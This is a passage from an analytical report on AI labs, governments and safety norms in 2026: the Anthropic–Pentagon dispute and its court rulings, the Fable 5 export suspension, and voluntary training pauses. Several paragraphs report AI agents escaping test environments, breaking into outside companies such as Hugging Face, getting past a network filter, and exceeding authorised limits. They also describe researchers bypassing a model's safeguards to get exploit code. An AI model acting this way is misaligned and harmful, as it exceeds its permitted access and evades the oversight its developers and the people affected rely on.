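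All four explanations are about staff, but the choice facing Google's leaders had also changed. Google faced no penalty for leaving Maven comparable to the one Anthropic received in 2026. By the time Google signed, its leaders had seen the government exclude Anthropic from defence work for refusing similar terms. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had direct power, and that protest worked by making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. By that reasoning, the same protest achieves less once the company is also penalised for refusing.

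This explanation seems the most convincing, and it favours the state-led account. Microsoft is a reason for caution, however, because its managers overrode their staff in 2018, when the government had made no such threat. Google had also been returning to military work for years before 2026, so its leaders may have needed little pressure.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees and executives both signed "Pacing the Frontier", the largest letter of 2026. It appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signers, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026).

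*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the breach shook even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who later said the industry might have to pace development.

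Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An employee whose chief executive has signed risks little by joining in and may even feel some pressure to do so. The letter is therefore weaker evidence than the much smaller petition to Pichai that employees will take risks to uphold a norm.

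It does show that people at competing labs share a concern, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of professional pressure would predict. The signers also took their request to a government rather than to their employers, which fits the market account.

### Staff who keep quiet

Some employees may be silent because their contracts require it. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that some DeepMind staff in Britain had signed contracts forbidding them from ever criticising the company publicly. Google says it does not enforce such terms against former employees and has removed them from new contracts. Existing staff wanted their contracts changed too. According to Steinhorn, the company began looking at how to amend the older contracts after Liguori published hers. Staff protest can evidently still influence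 Google's management when the concession is minor.

Others may not know what their work is for. Only 17% of CSET's respondents always knew who funded their projects. They were also divided over whether speaking up would help, with 46% thinking their input mattered to their company's funding decisions and 35% disagreeing.

Employees who stay silent may be afraid, unaware of the issue, resigned to it or in agreement with management. Petitions miss opponents who are afraid to sign but attract the people who care most, so they can understate or overstate opposition. A union ballot at DeepMind would avoid some of these problems because all eligible staff could vote in secret. But they would be voting on union representation, and someone could vote yes to get better holiday pay without objecting to the Pentagon contract.

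## The US dispute over military use of AI models

Google signed its Pentagon contract even though some of its staff objected. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected, and the company refused. Anthropic then sued, and the lawsuit made public emails, memos and sworn statements from the negotiations. These documents show how a government and a lab bargained over a norm in more detail than policy texts can.

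### From contract to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The two-year agreement that followed in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military customers forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They were otherwise looser than its commercial terms, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

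In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department now wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction so that the department and its contractors could use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording from December until early March.

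Relations worsened after a military operation abroad. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's part in the operation in a conversation with a software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted press articles identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

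On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger.

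Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, with six months for departments that needed to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade every company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and other agencies were cutting off access to Claude.

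The formal findings came after the announcement. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and on 3 March Hegseth made determinations under two laws. The department was still trying to buy from Anthropic after labelling it a threat. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

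### The case for elected authority

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Many people would accept the principle behind the accusation, which is that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the armed forces may fight, and nobody elected Anthropic to add further rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, states a moderate version for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier taking on a critical military role and then reserving control over lawful uses.

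The principle is stronger when the military cannot quickly change supplier. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Such commanders need to know beforehand what their software will do. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two limits. A commander under fire can hardly wait for a supplier to answer. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described the same proposal as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

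Michael's memo went further and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. According to Anthropic's evidence, which went unanswered, the company cannot access a model once the department has deployed it and cannot see what users type. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The government dropped the claim about deployed models and then argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas raised a related point when the Washington appeals court heard the other case in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI would be "totally different" within three months, so the department would depend on whatever Anthropic trained next.

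This is a better argument than the one about sabotage, because tests only sample a model's behaviour and can miss problems. But it applies to every lab, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was a loss of trust, which the government attributed largely to the company's public criticism.

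### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Amodei wrote in his February statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed only that a supplier may decline to provide its product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic doubted Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to use Claude only lawfully gives no protection against such surveillance, because Congress may never have considered it. Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

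A defender of the department could reply that Congress should change the law if it is out of date. Anthropic can agree and still refuse to supply Claude for surveillance in the meantime. The two sides therefore disagree more about what a company owes its government while the law has gaps than about who makes the law.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in May that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was claiming a veto over the military, because one company's refusal cannot prevent the military from doing something that another company will help it do, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors.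 The answer would be weaker if all the leading labs refused the same uses, since together they could block a policy that elected officials had chosen.

In a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case, FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, and several other groups argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards, as well as its public statements. If judges accepted this, a government would find it much harder to punish a lab for the behaviour it trains into a model. Lin relied on the narrower ground that Anthropic had a right to speak publicly about the limits it set.

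The sides still disagree about what Anthropic forbids. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. RedState reports that the company has allowed weapons development, and Lin found that it had insisted on only two restrictions. Michael may have meant other terms, such as those for commercial customers. His version makes the exclusion easier to defend, because few people would expect an army to rely on a supplier that refuses all work on weapons.

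### Lin's ruling of 27 August

The older of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains had exposed military computer systems to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier over the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Lin held that an American company openly enforcing its contract did not fit this definition.

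Lin also found that Hegseth had gone beyond what the law permits even against a real adversary. The law covers purchases for sensitive national security systems. It gives the secretary no power over other federal agencies and does not let him stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. The Justice Department had already retreated on this point. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a commentary published by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the department. Under this designation, they could even use it as a general tool for writing military software.

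The law requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth asserted this, but neither Michael's memo nor the letters to Congress described any alternative the department had considered. The government also admitted to procedural errors.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same without the speech.

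The government argued that it had acted because of the contract, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and was excluded only after it refused the new clause. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the same limits for two years while praising Claude. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin set the measures aside but stressed that the department remained free to choose its AI supplier.

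### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, codified at 41 U.S.C. 4713, defines risk more broadly than the older law. Katsas wrote the appeals court's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to the National Law Review, the opinion rests largely on the word "manipulate", which does not appear in the older law's list.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
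|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Lin, in California | D.C. Circuit, by 2 to 1 |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
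| Did it owe Anthropic a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
| Outcome | Set aside | Upheld |

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that there was no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. On this reading, the risk was certain because Anthropic openly says that it trains Claude this way.

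The majority also accepted that no milder measure would suffice. In its view, Hegseth could choose a complete break over the delay and expense of reviewing each military system that used Claude. Anthropic complained of damage to its reputation, but the judges doubted that an ordinary cancellation for the same reasons would have hurt less. They also noted that the company's reported value had since passed $900 billion.

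Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented. Judges often use the specific words in a list to interpret a general phrase at the end. She applied that principle to argue that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith, if officials disliked those restrictions.

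Each side has a sound textual argument. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and judges usually assume that a change of wording signals a change of meaning. But if any deliberate change to a product counts as manipulation, the word "maliciously" in the same sentence is almost redundant, because a supplier that added an unwanted function without malice would be covered anyway.

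The National Law Review suggests that the majority's reading could also apply outside AI, to an online software company that can cut off customers who do not pay or to a developer that sends out updates.

Although the dispute began over a contract, the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters most to AI labs because it upheld the exclusion largely on the basis of what Anthropic trains into Claude. Lin had found that the military usage limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a lab could sign an "all lawful uses" clause and still meet the court's definition if its model refuses any requests at all. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so whether the ruling harms them depends mostly on whether officials choose to act.

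### The disagreement over retaliation

One designation could be blocked while the other remained in force because they rested on different statutes. But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the difference in statutes does not explain, since both considered events from the same few weeks and much of the same evidence.

The department continued to negotiate after Anthropic criticised it in public. The D.C. Circuit took this as a sign that officials did not mind the criticism and acted only because the company refused their terms. Lin thought the continued talks showed that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic in public and then quietly reach a deal.

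Lin's account better explains why Michael's memo repeatedly mentions what Anthropic told the press. But Amodei published essays on AI safety for years and kept his contracts, which fits the appeals court's account better. The order of events cannot show which account is right, because Amodei gave his final refusal and his public criticism in the same statement, one day before the punishment. A clearer test would need a lab that refused the clause without criticizing it publicly, or one that accepted the clause and kept criticizing it.

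If the D.C. Circuit is right, other labs can expect to lose government business over the restriction itself. If Lin is right, a lab might keep a restriction by not talking about it, and outsiders would then know even less about which norms labs hold.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. It complained that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no hostile motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which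 threats it had in mind.

The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Retired military officers, former judges, technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google had also supported Anthropic at the earlier stage. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows only one outside brief for the department, from Thayer. The imbalance suggests that many contractors fear the precedent more than they welcome a competitor's exclusion, though it does not show that Anthropic has the better legal argument. The trade associations told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment without any findings or process.

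On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the breadth of the ruling, but courts rarely grant rehearings, and the government did not have to show that the panel was right about everything. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the panel's ruling may not last.

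The exclusion from defence work still stands. In April the same three judges declined to suspend it while the case went on. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the department's supply of AI during a war.

### What the other labs accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI and Google have both said they oppose largely the same uses as Anthropic. They differ from Anthropic mainly in where they put their limits and who can enforce them.

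A supplier can object if a customer breaks a limit in their contract, but only if it finds out. Anthropic would have struggled to find out. ClaudeGov, its version of Claude for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot intervene. A limit in law binds the government whatever the contract contains, though Congress or the department can change many of the rules without asking the lab. A limit trained into the model works even when nobody is monitoring its use, but it can also block legitimate work, as when the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

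OpenAI announced its agreement on the night of 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it reflected the principles of prohibiting domestic mass surveillance and keeping humans responsible for the use of force. He added that the department already followed both principles in its law and policy, and that OpenAI would build its own technical safeguards. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI said it had added clearer wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

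Amodei told his staff in a memo, later obtained by the press, that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day it took his customer, so his opinion should be discounted somewhat. His criticism would be fair if OpenAI's limits only restate existing law, since they would then add little and might weaken if the law did. But if OpenAI controls safeguards in the model or the software around it, it may be able to prevent more prohibited uses than Anthropic could with a contract whose breach it would never see. The companies' announcements do not establish which has the stricter limits in practice.

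Google's written position is weaker. It repeated its opposition to these uses when it signed an agreement for classified work in April, but opposing a use does not give a company the right to stop it or, as Google's own staff had warned, the means to detect it.

Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful uses" on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. Under that standard, the contract needs no limits beyond the law. Fear of being punished like Anthropic may help explain Google's decision two months later, but it explains xAI's less well, because the government had not yet punished anyone when xAI agreed.

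By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. The list of suppliers does not show what terms each one negotiated. Unlike a company that sells only its own models, Microsoft and Amazon do much of their government business by providing cloud computing on which other companies' software runs. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud, for example, so an order that contractors stop using Anthropic's products affects Amazon's sales. Such companies have a commercial reason to dislike the designation even if they do not object to the clause.

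The government made similar demands of several labs and got different answers. All of them except Anthropic supplied the department on terms it would accept. But OpenAI and Google told the public that they had kept some limits, which they would be unlikely to have done if their staff and customers were indifferent. These audiences therefore influenced how the two companies described their agreements, even though government pressure may have decided the terms.

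### What government pressure changed

The government clearly changed who supplies it. Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. The government also changed its standard terms for suppliers through the "any lawful use" clause in Hegseth's January strategy. A lab that wants government contracts now has to start from that wording and argue for exceptions.

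The dispute also changed some of Anthropic's terms. During the talks, the company gave up most of its remaining restrictions on military customers, which attracted far less attention than its refusal to give up the last two. Ordinary bargaining with a large customer could explain this, and Anthropic may not have valued those restrictions much. But anyone who looks only at the two limits it kept will underestimate how much it conceded.

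Despite the pressure, Anthropic still held those two limits in November, nine months after Hegseth's deadline. It risked losing much more than the $200 million agreement. Anthropic told Lin that if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. These were Anthropic's own estimates as the plaintiff, and Lin's injunction of 26 March prevented some of the harm.

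Anthropic could afford the cost. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. In Feaver's terms, the punishment was severe but did not outweigh what Anthropic gained by keeping its limits, whether that was a clear conscience, the loyalty of its staff or its reputation with other customers. A smaller lab that earned most of its money from defence might have given way even if it held the same beliefs.

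The government also weakened its own threat when its lawyers argued in California that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that the company could not have escaped punishment by signing. But Hegseth's original offer was conditional, and Amodei could not have known in February what government lawyers would argue months later.

Other parts of the government still wanted the company's help. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. This demand probably made it easier for Anthropic to refuse one department.

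### What a single case can prove

Anthropic has kept two norms for nine months despite a president's open hostility. This counts against the strongest version of the state-led account, that no lab can keep a norm for long once its government is determined to break it. A single exception would refute that claim, but nine months is not very long.

The government threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act but never did, so nobody knows whether it could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin suspended the government-wide ban within a month of Trump's announcement. Anthropic's limits therefore survived partly because an independent court protected the company while it held out, which makes the case at least as much evidence about American law as about one lab's convictions.

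All the labs faced the same government in the same year, yet they gave different answers, which is evidence that national posture is not a complete explanation. But the labs also differ in their founders, revenue, dependence on government work and leaders' relations with the president. No method can separate these influences with only one demand and half a dozen companies. Anthropic was also the lab most likely to refuse, having told the department that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose, so its refusal is a poor guide to what a typical lab would do.

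This administration may also be a poor guide to how other governments would act. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment in insulting social media posts before officials had written down any reasons. Lin drew much of her evidence of retaliation from those posts. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a more discreet administration could demand the same clause and exclude a lab while leaving far less for a court to object to.

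A later president might instead drop the demand. If the state-led account is right, the labs that accepted "all lawful uses" should then restore their old restrictions. If they keep selling on the same terms, competition for government business would explain their acceptance better than government pressure.

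## Decisions to pause or release in 2026

In June 2026, the Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw a model because officials thought its safeguards were too weak. At the time, the Department of War was excluding the company for putting too many limits on Claude. In August and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held back training or models without being ordered to, although President Trump was promising that America would not slow down.

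### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

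The government therefore caused the suspension, but it is less clear whether the suspension was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government's letter did not include the details outsiders would need to check the government's claims.

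*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that officials had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. If the report is accurate, informal pressure was not enough and it took a legal order to get Fable pulled.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the federal government had approved, according to AP's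 *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026).

This is some of the best evidence for the state-led account. Within 18 days, government pressure changed how a lab's product behaved, even though the lab thought the problem was minor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet submitting models for assessment was voluntary under the order Trump had signed ten days before the directive. Bove points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could turn off at will.

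Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to block dangerous models, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic did not object to the government having this power, but complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had acted without a transparent process set out in law. It added that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases.

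### Pauses by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached "critical", the top level of the company's cyber risk scale. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

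Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and some riskier training. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, paused all other training, testing and operation involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

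| Decision | Trigger | Length | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses deployment training | Hugging Face incident and possible "critical" cyber risk | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | GPT-6 Astra's release began on 3 September |
| Anthropic halts external cyber tests and some training | Followed breaches during its own tests | Several weeks | Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September |
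| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models | Agent's escape on 20 September | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | GPT-6 Astra had already reached customers |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | No October release | GPT-6 Astra had already reached customers |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that his company had also delayed a Muse model, citing safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

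The labs paused because of things their own systems had done or might be able to do, not because of a law or a government order. The pauses stopped only particular kinds of training or testing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released a major model within a week of ending or announcing a pause. The government had kept Fable 5 off the market for longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in August.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

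On 12 September, six weeks after lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", their chief executives took up the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared that a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger, whereas slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

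He proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

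Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. It did not promise to slow its own development unless others did too, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The commitment still mattered, because outsiders could not trust any later agreement on pace without someone inside each lab to verify it.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later qualified this, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

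Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Zuckerberg did not support it, and cited Meta's delayed model while implying that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. This suggests he thought each lab could make such decisions alone.

Anthropic's evaluators have since started work, but critics question how independent they can be. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It also reports that METR, the research organisation Amodei named as a model evaluator, gets some of its funding from a philanthropy whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors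 answer to the state, while Accenture has an obvious financial reason to keep Anthropic happy. The objection to METR is weaker because it concerns personal ties, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed legislation instead. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

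### The government's answer

Trump rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, and Alberto reports that Altman answered indirectly by suggesting that Trump could win a Nobel Peace Prize. In late September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted by CBS News. In the White House Accord of 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI undertook to:

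- monitor their models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, and make sure they do not hack other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check these controls and fix problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the whole system.

The one-page accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that, for now, it creates no government auditor or common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive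 order and industry accord*, the vice president also praises working with AI companies over regulating them.

The Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay and adopted a weaker form of his first step. Outside evaluators would assess each lab's controls, but the text does not guarantee them the same access as employees. The Accord set no limit on the pace of development. Its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's, and Zuckerberg called the Accord a "significant positive step". This partly supports the lobbying account, because the government endorsed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to do but omitted the measures that they could not carry out without government help.

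Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this with the June order on assessing models before release. Between June and September, safety concerns grew while federal policy became lighter. On 4 October Trump created an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead. It is also to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

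The administration moved towards the international part of Amodei's plan. On 25 September it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a wider dialogue on the technology, and Amodei welcomed both. The channel can keep one side's accident from alarming the other, but it does not require either to develop AI more slowly. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance.

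### Competition law and joint slowing

Amodei wanted coordination because labs that pause together can each keep their position relative to the others. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The law therefore discourages labs from slowing down together, although each remains free to do so alone, when it would lose the most ground to competitors.

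Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter AI labs from cooperating, even when the fear has little legal basis. The cooperation he considers useful includes testing one another's models, sharing incident reports, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Labs already do some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information.

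The legal risk grows when companies go from sharing information about dangers to coordinating decisions about products. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That statement covers warnings and defensive measures. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that it does not necessarily cover the pace of development, the capabilities of models or the timing of releases. A law that protects some joint research offers only partial protection. The two agencies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in 2024.

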